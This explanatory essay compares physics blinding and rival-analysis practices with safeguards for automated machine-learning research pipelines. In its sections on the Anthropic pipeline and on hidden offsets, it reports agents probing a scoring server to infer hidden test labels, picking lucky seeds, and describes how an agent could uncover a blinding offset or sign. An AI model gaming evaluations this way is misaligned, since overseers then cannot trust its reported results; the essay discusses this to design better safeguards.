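# Which physics blinding and rival-team safeguards work for automated machine learning research

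## How physicists hide results and run rival analyses, and what an automated pipeline does instead

Blinding means hiding some of the data or the result from whoever makes the analysis choices until those choices are final. The familiar example is the double-blind drug trial, in which neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting the placebo. Particle physicists adopted blinding around 1990, and some also have separate teams analyse the same data, or measure the same quantity, without seeing one another's answers. Both safeguards are based on the suspicion that people who can see where a result is heading will push it in that direction, usually without noticing.

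An automated pipeline is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets machine learning experiments with little or no human input. It chooses each experiment by looking at the scores of earlier ones, which a physicist doing a blinded analysis is not allowed to do. Applying physicists' safeguards to such a system requires understanding how they work in physics and what conditions they depend on.

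### Experimenter's bias and its three routes

Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines experimenter's bias as an unintended influence that pushes a measurement toward earlier results or theoretical predictions. Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* quotes Frank Dunnington, who measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio in 1932, warning that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value", for instance by looking only for corrections that push the number toward that value. Physicists can measure an ordinary bias, such as a detector missing some particles, or at least estimate it and widen the error bar to cover it. Nobody can estimate the size of an experimenter's bias, because its source is the person doing the estimating, so physicists have to prevent it instead.

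Selection cuts are one way an analyst's preferences can bias a result. A detector records many events (collisions or decays), most of them of no interest, and analysts filter them with rules such as "keep only events above this energy". Often any threshold within a wide range would work equally well, but the result varies slightly by chance from one threshold to the next. An analyst who can see the result while choosing may, in good faith, settle on thresholds that move it in the direction they hoped for.

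Klein and Roodman put numbers on how little of this it takes. Start with 2,500 events in the region where a signal might appear, and apply ten cuts in a row, each of which truly keeps 90% of events. Now suppose the analyst has tuned the cuts so that each keeps 1% more events in that region than it should. The apparent significance of the excess is

S = (1.01^10 − 1) × √(2,500 × 0.9^10) ≈ 0.105 × 29.5 ≈ 3.1

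The second factor describes unbiased cuts, which would leave about 872 events. A count of that size typically fluctuates by about its square root, 29.5. The first factor is the bias from ten increases of 1%, which compound to 10.5% and add about 91 events. Although this example contains no real signal, that excess looks like one of about 3 sigma (three standard deviations), which chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries.

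Klein and Roodman admit that the example assumes a slightly unrealistic level of persistence from the analyst. The number of events surviving the first cut varies by chance by less than 1%, so producing an average bias of 1% over ten cuts takes hard work or a lucky initial fluctuation. A program that can try thousands of settings overnight can do it more easily. The same ten cuts would show no excess in a fresh dataset, because the analyst fitted them to chance fluctuations in the original data.

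The second, cruder route is to choose which events to keep after looking at them. In a search for a very rare process, the result may depend on a few events, and almost any event has something odd about it if examined closely enough. An analyst who inspects them one by one can find a reason to throw out an unwelcome event, and so claim a stricter limit than the data support, or a reason to keep a welcome one, and so claim a discovery. Klein and Roodman think this may be the most dangerous form of bias.

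They think the most common is the third, which is to stop when the answer looks right. Four measurements of the speed of light made between 1930 and 1940 agree closely with one another but differ by about 17 kilometres per second from the value established by later, far more precise work. One possible explanation, offered in a later analysis, is that investigators look for errors while their number disagrees with the accepted one and stop when it agrees. Roodman points out that agreement with earlier results gives no real information about whether a measurement is internally correct. Investigators who stop checking once their results agree therefore leave any remaining mistakes in place.

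How often this happens is hard to prove. Klein and Roodman took the published histories of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron, and tested whether new measurements had clustered around the average that physicists believed at the time or around the modern value. They used χ², a measure of scatter that should be close to the number of independent data points if only chance is at work. It was 131 for 83 points around the old averages and 250 for about 82 around the modern values. The measurements did lean toward what physicists already believed, but Klein and Roodman decline to call this proof, since laboratories that shared a flawed technique would leave the same pattern. They argue that blinding takes so little effort that the mere possibility of bias is enough to justify it.

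### Hiding the signal, or hiding the answer

What to hide depends on the measurement. For rare processes the standard method is the hidden signal box, which the E791 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory introduced in a search for a decay of the kaon (a short-lived particle) into a muon and an electron. On theoretical grounds, the physicists did not expect the decay to happen, but they knew that if it did, it would show up in a small rectangle on a plot of the two outgoing particles' combined mass and sideways momentum. They hid every event inside a box around that rectangle, tuned their rules for selecting events on the data outside it, and only then opened the box. It was empty, and they published an upper limit on how often the decay can occur.

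The method requires analysts to know in advance where the signal will be and to be able to predict from the surrounding data how many background events will fall inside the box. It is safer to draw the box larger than seems necessary, because analysts can shrink it later but cannot enlarge it. The drawback is that nobody sees the inside until late in the analysis. Klein and Roodman retell the story of a physicist who spent a search for a rare pion decay reducing backgrounds, because an earlier experiment had put the decay rate below one in a million. After news came from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, of a signal near one in ten thousand, the physicist looked and found that the signal had been in the data since the first day.

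In precision measurements, the analysts have to see all their events, so they hide the final number instead. Dunnington's result depended on an angle in the apparatus, so Dunnington asked the machinist to make the angle close to 340 degrees but not exactly that, and measured it only after the rest of the analysis was complete. A group at Irvine testing Newton's law of gravity in the 1980s knew one of its test masses only to within 1%, while someone outside the group kept the exact figure.

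Modern experiments mostly do it in software, with a hidden offset, a secret number added to the result so that analysts see changes in it but not its true value. The KTeV experiment at Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory near Chicago, was the first to use one. It was measuring a quantity written ε′/ε, which describes a slight difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays. Two earlier experiments disagreed about it by some 2.5 standard deviations, and theorists' predictions ranged from a few ten-thousandths to about 15, so there was no shortage of numbers to drift toward. The fitting program therefore displayed

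hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

where a random number generator had picked both the sign and the constant C. It drew C from a bell curve about 60 ten-thousandths wide, broad enough to swamp every earlier measurement and prediction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unblinded result is 20 ten-thousandths, the secret sign is minus and C is −35. The analysts see −55. If they improve a correction and the unblinded result rises by 1, they see −56. They learn how much the correction matters, which they need to know, but not whether it moved the result up or down, or toward anybody's prediction. KTeV had to remove the secret sign early to work out all its uncertainties, but it kept the constant until one week before the announcement.

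A hidden offset protects only the number it is added to. Physicists on the BABAR experiment, which measured another difference between matter and antimatter, found that an ordinary plot of decay times revealed the size of the effect even when the fitting program hid it. They had to disguise the plot too, by flipping one of its two curves and shifting the time axis. A simple offset does not work for measurements that depend on counting events, so physicists can instead mix an unknown number of false events into the data and remove them at the end.

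### The muon g−2 measurement

The fullest example of these practices is the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which published its final result in June 2025. The muon is a particle like the electron but about 200 times heavier. It has a tiny internal magnet that wobbles in a magnetic field like a spinning top, at a speed that depends on a number called g. In the simplest theory, g is exactly 2. The muon's magnetic anomaly, (g − 2)/2, measures the small excess over 2, which arises from the fleeting particles that surround the muon. Undiscovered particles would contribute to it too. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had disagreed with theory by 2.4 parts per million, so the Fermilab physicists started work knowing both the value Brookhaven had measured and the value that would agree with theory.

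They store muons in a magnetic ring 14 metres across. The muons decay into positrons, which curl inward and strike 24 detectors. The number of high-energy positrons falls away as the muons die out, and it ripples as they wobble:

N(t) = N₀ · e^(−t/γτ) · [1 + A · cos(ωt − φ)]

Here N₀ sets the scale, γτ is the lifetime of the fast-moving muons, A and φ are the size and starting point of the ripple, and ω is the frequency the experiment measures, about 229,000 cycles per second. Dividing ω by the separately measured strength of the magnetic field gives the anomaly.

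That formula has five adjustable numbers. The real fits have more than 30, according to Charity (2025), in *Highlights from muon g − 2*, because the beam's position and width oscillate as it goes round. The analysts must also correct for positrons that arrive together and for detectors whose response drops under load. They had plenty of room to steer the result unconsciously. Leaving out the main beam oscillations alone could shift it by hundreds of parts per billion, according to Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, and the experiment was aiming for a total uncertainty of 140 parts per billion.

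The first layer of blinding was in the hardware. The detectors took their timing from a master clock nominally running at 40 megahertz. Before data-taking, someone detuned it to a secret frequency between 39.997 and 39.999 megahertz. The analysts converted clock ticks into seconds as if the clock still ran at 40, so every frequency they measured was too high by the same unknown fraction. At 39.998, for example, the muon frequency would be off by about 11 cycles per second, while its uncertainty in the largest of the final datasets is about 0.04 cycles per second. No analyst could undo this by reading the code, because no file contained the true times.

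The true clock frequency was the key that turns the hidden result into the real one, and the people who knew it were the key-holders. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) state in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* that Fermilab physicists outside the collaboration set and monitored the clock, and name them in the acknowledgements as Greg Bock, Joe Lykken and Rick Ford. Earlier papers mention two people. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) reports that two Fermilab staff independent of the collaboration detuned the clock, and *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) reports that only two outsiders knew the frequency. The key-holders kept the clock covered and locked against the collaboration, and checked it weekly, according to *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment*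 (2020). A drifting clock would have ruined the measurement, so the experimenters mixed its signal with that of a second blinded clock to confirm that the master clock was steady without learning its frequency.

The second layer was in software, and it kept the analysis groups blind to one another. The collaboration's *Detailed Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2024) gives the recipe. Each group's fit reported a number R, in parts per million, defined by

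measured frequency = reference frequency × (1 + [R − ΔR] × 10⁻⁶)

where ΔR was a secret offset of up to 24 either way, different for each group. Two groups with identical answers would see different values of R, and two groups with matching values of R would have no reason to celebrate. To make the offset, a group chose a phrase, and a program turned the phrase into the seed of a random number generator. This lock was weaker than the one on the clock. A group that knew its own phrase could presumably have run the generator by hand and found its own offset. For physicists who want to be blinded, that is good enough.

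The number of groups varies by result and by source. Seven groups analysed the data behind the second result, published in 2023. For the final result, Aguillard and colleagues describe five teams running eight analyses, seven of which entered the average. Israel (2025), in *Measurement of the muon's anomalous spin precession frequency*, describes seven independent groups with equal weight. Five is the safer number for judging independence, but even that may overstate it, because four of the seven averaged analyses used the same method to reconstruct positrons from detector pulses. The analyses did differ in how they corrected for overlapping positrons and modelled the beam, and two further teams calculated the magnetic field with separate code.

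The groups revealed the hidden part of the data, a step called unblinding, in two stages. Each group first finished its own analysis and put it through independent review. Then all the groups switched to one common secret offset, which let them compare results without knowing the true value. The comparison exposed small faults in two of the seven averaged analyses, and fixing them changed the results by a few parts per billion. The collaboration then froze everything, including the corrections and the magnetic field measurement, and voted on whether to remove the clock offset. Charity reports that the vote had to be unanimous.

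On 3 June 2025 the collaboration announced an anomaly of 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. This agrees with the experiment's 2021 and 2023 results, according to Fermilab's *Muon g-2 announces most precise measurement of the magnetic anomaly of the muon*. The theorists' 2020 prediction disagreed with the measurement, but their 2025 prediction, which uses a different method for the hardest part of the calculation, agrees with it. Nobody can reasonably suspect the experimenters of steering their result toward either prediction.

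### What blinding leaves alone

Blinding solves "one and only one problem", according to Klein and Roodman, which is the influence of the experimenter's expectations. A blind analysis can still be wrong because of a faulty instrument or method. They add that there is no reason to publish a result known to be wrong merely because the analysis was blind, though anyone who changes an analysis after unblinding should say so.

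While preparing its final result, the muon collaboration found three things to correct in its earlier results, all of which it had obtained blind. They were a sign error, a slow sag in the detectors' response, and stray magnetic fields from the device that kicks muons into orbit. The three corrections happened to point the same way, and together they moved the 2023 result by 98 parts per billion, nearly half its stated uncertainty. Rival analyses had not prevented these problems either. The sag affected detectors that every group relied on, and the sign error was in a correction that the collaboration applied to the groups' frequencies afterwards. The collaboration did settle all three corrections before it unblinded the new data, so it could not choose them to make the old and new results agree.

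Klein and Roodman value independent analyses highly as a way of finding errors, but hold that blinding prevents experimenter's bias much more directly. Two teams that know the accepted value and can see their own results may both keep looking for mistakes until they reach it, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. Rival analyses catch mistakes that one team makes and another doesn't, while blinding stops all the teams from drifting toward the same value. The muon collaboration needed both, and the order in which it used them mattered. If the groups had compared notes from the start, the first to finish would have set the accepted value for the rest.

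### An automated pipeline at work

Machine learning researchers were holding back data before research was automated. They divide their examples into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, then score candidate models on the validation set to decide which method and settings to use and when to stop. They leave the test set alone until the end. As with the ten biased cuts, choices tuned on one set of data look better on that set than they really are, and fresh data gives a fairer measure. In an automated pipeline, the search agent reads earlier results and picks the next experiment. It may use validation scores to guide that choice, but it has no access to the sealed test set, which is used only to confirm a finished result.

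In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a study that shows such a pipeline in action. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave it a problem from AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers imitate that situation by letting a small, weak model teach a larger, stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples, with many mistakes, and the question is how to train the strong model on those labels so that it ends up better than its teacher. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

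PGR = (score of the method − score of the weak teacher) / (score of the strong model trained on correct labels − score of the weak teacher)

If the weak teacher gets 60% right, the strong model with correct labels gets 80%, and a new method gets 75%, the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the method only matched the teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as training on correct labels.

The pipeline ran nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel. Each had its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and its own broad starting direction. The agents were otherwise free to propose ideas, write code, train models and analyse the results. They worked with two small models, of roughly half a billion and four billion parameters, so that a training run took less than two hours. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. One set of test examples came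 from the same sources as the training data, and another came from different sources.

Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels for both training and test data from the agents' sandboxes. To score a method, an agent sent the method's predictions to a remote server, which held the labels and returned a PGR. Two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, which took a combined 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

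The server kept the correct labels out of the agents' reach, as a key-holder does in a blinded physics analysis, but it showed agents the true score after every submission. A muon analyst worked for years without seeing the true frequency, whereas these agents could submit as often as they liked and used each score to choose their next experiment. Wen and colleagues write that "essentially our test set is a validation set". Withholding the labels therefore guarded against copying the answers but did nothing about experimenter's bias. "Bias" is an odd word here, because a physicist leans toward a number without meaning to, while the agents' assigned job was to raise the number. In an extreme case, an agent openly automated the equivalent of tuning selection cuts. It trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the run that scored best, used that model to train the next, and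 repeated the cycle.

The nine agents posted their findings to a shared forum and copied one another's code, by design, to make progress quickly. They were not rival teams either, because a rival run is a second attempt at the same question made without seeing the first attempt's result. If all nine agents agreed that a method works, that would be much weaker evidence than the agreement of the muon groups.

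Some of the 0.97 is clearly real, because the best method also worked on two tasks the agents had not used in their search, checking mathematical answers and checking computer code. A second method worked for mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried another of the leading methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. However, the 0.97 was measured on the same data that guided the agents' search, and the comparison with 0.23 is between 800 hours of such searching and a week of work by two people.

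### Four conditions that physics relies on

The muon procedure worked because the experiment met four conditions that physicists could take for granted, but an automated pipeline can lack all four.

The ring stopped taking data in 2023, and nothing an analyst decided in 2024 could change what the detectors had recorded. It therefore made sense for analysts to finish all their choices before looking at the results. In an automated pipeline, each choice produces new data because the next experiment is a new training run. If the search agent isn't allowed to see any results until it has made its last choice, it has no evidence to guide its choices.

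Muon analysts could judge a fit without knowing the true frequency, by checking the leftover scatter, whether the 24 detectors agreed with one another, and whether the result held steady when they started the fit later. Roodman names searches for new particles of unknown mass as a hard case for blinding, since nobody knows which part of the data to hide, and adds that these may be the measurements most open to bias. Blinding is often hard in machine learning too, because the score is both the result and the way a researcher finds out that the code has a bug.

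The muon's anomaly has the same true value in Illinois as in New York, so when two groups' measurements differed by more than chance allows, at least one group had made a mistake. The collaboration could also calculate how much its twenty overlapping analyses should scatter, and check that they scattered no more than that. A PGR, by contrast, depends on the pair of models, the dataset and the training method. Two runs that differ in these can produce different values and both be correct, so their disagreement is not evidence of an error.

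Finally, the Fermilab physicists who knew the clock frequency took no part in the analysis. They gave out a single number, once, when the collaboration had nothing left to decide, so the analysts could not query them along the way. Anthropic's agents could not open the scoring server, but they could query it repeatedly. By changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the PGR changed, they worked out the correct labels of some test examples.

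## Stating the claim when there is no single true value to find

The Brookhaven and Fermilab experiments measured the same property of the same particle. If both teams worked correctly, their results should differ only by chance and by errors they had already allowed for. Junk and Lyons (2021), in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, explain how physicists check this. They work out how often two correct experiments would differ by at least as much as these two did. They treat errors that both experiments share separately, because an error that moves both results together cannot explain a gap between them. If all the errors are independent, the size of the gap in standard deviations is

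z = |a − b| / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)

Suppose one team reports 100 ± 3 and another 107 ± 4. The gap is 7 and the combined uncertainty is 5, so z, the ratio of the two, is 1.4. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so the results agree. If the second team had reported 125 ± 4, z would be 5 and physicists would start looking for a mistake.

When results disagree, Junk and Lyons write, physicists ask whether one result is wrong, several are wrong, or some explanation would make all of them right. Finding such an explanation can be a great step forward in physics, but it is routine in machine learning because a training method's effect varies with the models, the data, model size, chance differences between runs and how much effort went into tuning.

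### Why two correct tests can disagree

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared eight methods of giving a language model further training, using the same code and the same family of models. One method, SimPO, trains the model to prefer the better of two answers. Another, supervised fine-tuning, trains it to imitate good answers. Li tested the results on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and ran five of the methods on both a 1.5-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model. Of those five, supervised fine-tuning came first on the smaller model, with 54.4%, and SimPO came last, with 38.7%. On the larger model, SimPO came first, with 85.8%, and supervised fine-tuning came last, with 76.4%, less than a point better than no further training. Two teams that each used only one of these models would have published opposite conclusions without either making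 an error.

The measured difference between the methods also depends on the scoring program. Li's program accepted answers only in a set format, which the large SimPO model followed closely and the fine-tuned one often didn't. By Li's figures, a more lenient program would have scored the two models at about 81% and 80%, so a third team using it would have found almost no difference between the methods.

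The better setting can reverse without a large change in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) deals with how many times to repeat a limited collection of text during training. At 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave better predictions than 24, but at 80 million parameters, 24 were clearly better.

Changing the task can make an effect disappear. Li compared five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and found that their scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. SimPO moved from last on GSM8K to second on MATH. But a score of 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the whole spread on MATH, and therefore the order of the methods there, could be chance.

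Two training runs can give noticeably different scores when they differ only in their random seed, a number that fixes chance elements such as the order in which the model sees its examples. Li later found that a software fault had made many of the runs ignore their seeds, so repeats came out identical and the results looked perfectly precise. Li fixed the fault and repeated the main comparisons at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not at 7 billion. SimPO's first place on the 7-billion-parameter model therefore rests on effectively a single run of each method. Its lead over the runner-up was about 2 points, no more than the spread Li found between seeds elsewhere, so the top two could easily swap places in a repeat. Its 9-point lead over supervised fine-tuning is well beyond that spread.

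### What a claim has to specify

The claim "Method M improves training" cannot be refuted, because whoever proposed it can always blame a failure on the wrong model or data. To make it testable, the person responsible for the pipeline has to record, before the confirming runs, the method, what it is compared with, the tasks and models the claim covers, the number of seeds, the compute budget, the smallest difference that counts and the scoring code.

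*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up to the Anthropic study, shows one way to specify the method in advance. Before training anything, each agent writes a short paper describing its method, without results. The system then freezes the text so that the agent can't redescribe its idea later to suit the score. A second AI model compares the text with the code and rejects the method if the code does something materially different or the text omits a detail needed to reproduce the run.

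The comparison is easier to get wrong, since a weak or badly prepared rival method makes any method look good. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) examined models that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning, which beat the original model by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then gave the original and fine-tuned models some practice on the test's own questions, with the correct answer to only one example. The lead almost vanished, although models that had learned from a stronger model's answers kept some of theirs. Much of the apparent gain in reasoning had come from familiarity with the kind of test. Researchers should therefore report how much preparation and tuning the rival method got, and ideally give both methods the same amount.

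Naming the tasks and models also means stating the claim's limits. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes an automated search for research ideas, states that the best ideas it found at small scale may not carry over to larger scales or other datasets, because the search did not test for that. A claim limited in this way is still useful, and a rival team knows which experiments could refute it.

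For the compute budget, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, provide a good template. They set automated pipelines nine goals, each with one quantity to reduce and several limits to respect. One goal is to

minimise the number of parameters, subject to
prediction error < 1.05 bits per byte
training compute ≤ 239.1 million operations per token
training memory ≤ 44 GiB

Each candidate gets one graphics chip of a stated type and up to ten minutes of training. The starting program has 50.3 million parameters, and the best pipeline reduced that to 13.2 million, which anyone with the same chip can check. However, every run uses the same seed. A pipeline may try up to 100 candidates and needs only one that scores below 1.05, so the winner may have met the limit by luck and might miss it with another seed. The results support the claim that this program met the limit on this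 seed, but it would take more runs to show that a model this small can reliably reach this quality.

The number of runs also determines how small a difference the test can detect. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation s, and each of two methods gets n runs, the smallest difference that the test will detect four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold, is roughly

d = 2.8 × s × √(2/n)

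Li ran DPO, the standard method of training on pairs of answers, with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If a rival method varies as much, the smallest difference that five runs of each can detect is about 4 points, or somewhat more, since the formula underestimates it for so few runs. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 80 runs of each.

When a study tries many methods, it needs even stronger evidence that the best one is an improvement. Li compared 19 variants with DPO, and the best was ahead by 4.1 points (p = 0.013). That would pass the 5% test for a single comparison, but among 19 attempts at least one is quite likely to look that good by chance. Li therefore required p to be below 0.05/19, or 0.0026, and did not count the variant as an improvement. An automated pipeline may try hundreds of methods. In Anthropic's follow-up, Chen and colleagues acknowledge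 that their best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150 noisy ones. The claim should be about the winning method's score when it is rerun with new seeds.

Stating the smallest detectable difference also helps keep the conclusion within what the data support. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) puts this difference at 0.054 for a comparison with three training seeds, and concludes that the runs establish the direction of an effect but not its size. Extra seeds do not make up for too few test questions. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) introduces an 899-question benchmark and warns that the benchmark cannot distinguish between two models less than about 2 points apart.

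With all the parts filled in, and invented numbers, a claim about the Anthropic task might read:

> Method M, as described in the frozen file, reaches a PGR at least 0.10 higher than the best of the four baselines on mathematics and coding questions that nobody used during the search, with the same weak and strong models. Each method gets 20 hours of tuning on one chip, and its PGR is scored with the attached code and averaged over ten new seeds.

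The claim is confirmed if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above 0.10, and refuted if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes 0.10, the test is inconclusive, though people often report this result as a failure.

### The Anthropic result at three widths

How much the PGR of 0.97 reported by Wen and colleagues establishes depends on how widely one reads it.

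The narrowest claim is that the method works on the original chat data with the original pair of models. Even this has not been cleanly confirmed, because the agents could see their scores on the chat test data throughout the search. A clean test would use chat examples that come from the same sources but had never been used to score any agent. It would take little effort and would show how much of the 0.97 came from fitting the test data.

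A wider reading of the claim is that the method works on other kinds of task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a test of two leading ideas on mathematics and coding data kept out of the search. The researchers could adjust settings such as the learning rate but could not add or remove parts of the method. The best idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

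Whether the best idea "generalised" depends on what the claim was. If it was meant to beat the methods people had tuned by hand, it passed on both tasks, since its 0.47 on code is about twice the human result. If it was meant to close nearly the whole gap, it passed on mathematics and failed on code. The second idea relies heavily on the strong model's own guesses before training, which are much poorer for code than for mathematics. Two teams could correctly report opposite results for it if one tested it only on mathematics, where it helps, and the other only on code, where it does harm.

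Two tasks are still a small sample, and the researchers did not choose them at random. They had kept mathematics and coding out of the search because agents found ways to solve them without using the weak teacher. One agent noticed, for example, that the most common answer to a maths problem is usually the correct one. Tricks of this kind also worked on test questions from other sources, so a claim about new tasks has to be tested on tasks of a different kind.

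The broadest claim is that the method would help train a commercial model. The researchers tested one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using a different set of chat preferences and Anthropic's production training system, and gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this idea the agents' "most effective method", but according to the research post, it had scored 0.78 on the original chat data. So the method that scored 0.97 and carried over to both new tasks does not appear to have been tested on the production system.

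The 0.5 points are also hard to interpret because they are points on an ordinary evaluation, not a share of the performance gap, so they can't be compared directly with 0.78. Without knowing the smallest gain the test could have detected, a reader can't tell whether the method didn't help or the test was too insensitive to show that it did. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Wen and colleagues suspect their own set-up, because they asked the model for its preference in only one very simple way. By the rule above, the production claim is open.

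In the follow-up study, Chen and colleagues built more variety into the search. Their agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery, and each agent had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring methods beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods chosen with the help of that benchmark also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. These are claims about the direction of the effect, and the bar is fairly low because an untrained model is easy to beat, but they could have failed for any of the ten behaviours.

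### Claims that do have a definite answer

Not every machine learning result depends on circumstances in this way. Once training is over, a model is a fixed object, and its accuracy on a defined population of questions is a single number, just like the muon's anomaly. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, define a model's true error as its average error over the whole population that the data come from. If the model was final before anyone looked at the test data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

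|measured error − true error| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of test examples. For 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.9 points. Two teams that each draw their own 5,000 examples from the population should rarely differ by more than 3.8 points. If they differ by 10, at least one of them has made a mistake or sampled from a different population.

Other results are even more clear-cut. Anyone who counts the parameters of a given model gets the same number. A program that checks a mathematical proof accepts or rejects it, and gives the same result every time. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means, but they don't need seeds or error bars for that. When a pipeline's output can take one of these forms, a disagreement between rival runs is again evidence of an error.

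### Rankings are more stable than scores, up to a point

A ranking falls between a fixed number and an effect that changes with every setting. The claim that A beats B may still hold on a different test even if both scores change.

The classic evidence comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original instructions for labelling them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The order of the models barely changed. On ImageNet the scores followed a straight line:

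new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, models that scored 70% and 80% on the old images would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones. Both scores drop by more than 11 points, but the gap between the models grows slightly. With 10,000 images, chance could account for only about 1 point of each drop. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and showed that they could recover nearly the original scores by choosing only the easiest images. Since careful people following the same instructions can build test sets whose scores differ by more than 11 points, a claim that gives an exact score has to name the exact test set.

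*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a more severe test. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as unlike it as possible. They then trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

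Language models are harder to rank consistently because they were trained on different data, some of which resembles the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so, ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When they fine-tuned every model on training data for each benchmark before testing it, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs. A ranking of models without this fine-tuning is a different claim from a ranking after it, and the second is more consistent across benchmarks.

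A ranking on one mix of questions holds for other samples of that mix, but not necessarily for a different mix. For *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, the researchers repeatedly drew a random half of their questions, keeping the balance between subjects, and the top model stayed first in 94% of the draws. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that when the balance itself changed, slightly more than half of the comparisons showed a significant shift in a model's rank.

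Most of this evidence concerns finished models or established designs facing new data. An automated pipeline usually needs the best training method on a small, cheap model to remain the best on a large, expensive one, which is harder. The reversals with SimPO and with repeated text show that it may not. Improvements to the pipeline itself may also fail to carry over from one model to another. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a research agent that rewrote the program directing its work, using one inexpensive model throughout. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the rewritten program beat the original with that model and with two stronger ones. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions, the gains were smaller, and for the strongest model the difference was within one standard error.

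## Hiding results from a system that uses them to choose its next experiment

A search agent needs results to choose its next experiment, so whoever sets up an automated pipeline can't hide all of them and has to decide which to hide until the end.

### Why a hidden offset fails

KTeV's hidden offset let physicists see changes in their result without seeing its true value, but a similar offset would not reduce the bias that an automated search creates, because adding the same number to every score never changes which one is highest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three training methods have true PGRs of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, and that the scoring server subtracts a secret 0.33 from each. The search agent receives 0.07, 0.22 and 0.37, and keeps the third method, as it would have done with the true scores.

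In KTeV, the hidden offset kept physicists from seeing how far their result was from the values they might have drifted toward. A pipeline is biased toward the highest score, and a hidden offset doesn't prevent this because the agent can still see which changes improve the score.

KTeV's secret sign hides improvements. If the server might have multiplied every score by −1, the agent can't tell whether a change helped or did harm, and half the time it would keep the worst method. This removes the bias only by stopping the search. The agent might also soon discover the sign by training a model on random labels, which is bound to score badly, and watching which way the displayed score moves. It can discover the offset just as easily, because the weak teacher's own predictions have a PGR of 0 by definition, so the score displayed for them is the offset.

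An offset still makes sense for one job, repeating a published experiment. The pipeline then has an expected value and, like the physicists who measured the speed of light in the 1930s, may stop looking for mistakes once it reaches that value. An offset would prevent this, as long as the pipeline can't score a model whose true result it already has.

### How far the best score overstates

Visible scores mislead even when the agent does nothing wrong. Suppose a pipeline has trained 20 models that all have a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and tests each on 1,000 items. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

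√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or 1.26 points

The agent keeps the model with the highest score. On average, the highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so

expected excess = 1.87 × 1.26 ≈ 2.4 points

The top-scoring of the 20 models gets 82.4% right on the test, but it would get about 80% on fresh items, like the other 19. This 2.4-point excess grows slowly with the number of models, reaching 3.2 points for 100 models and 4.1 for 1,000. Testing on four times as many items halves the excess.

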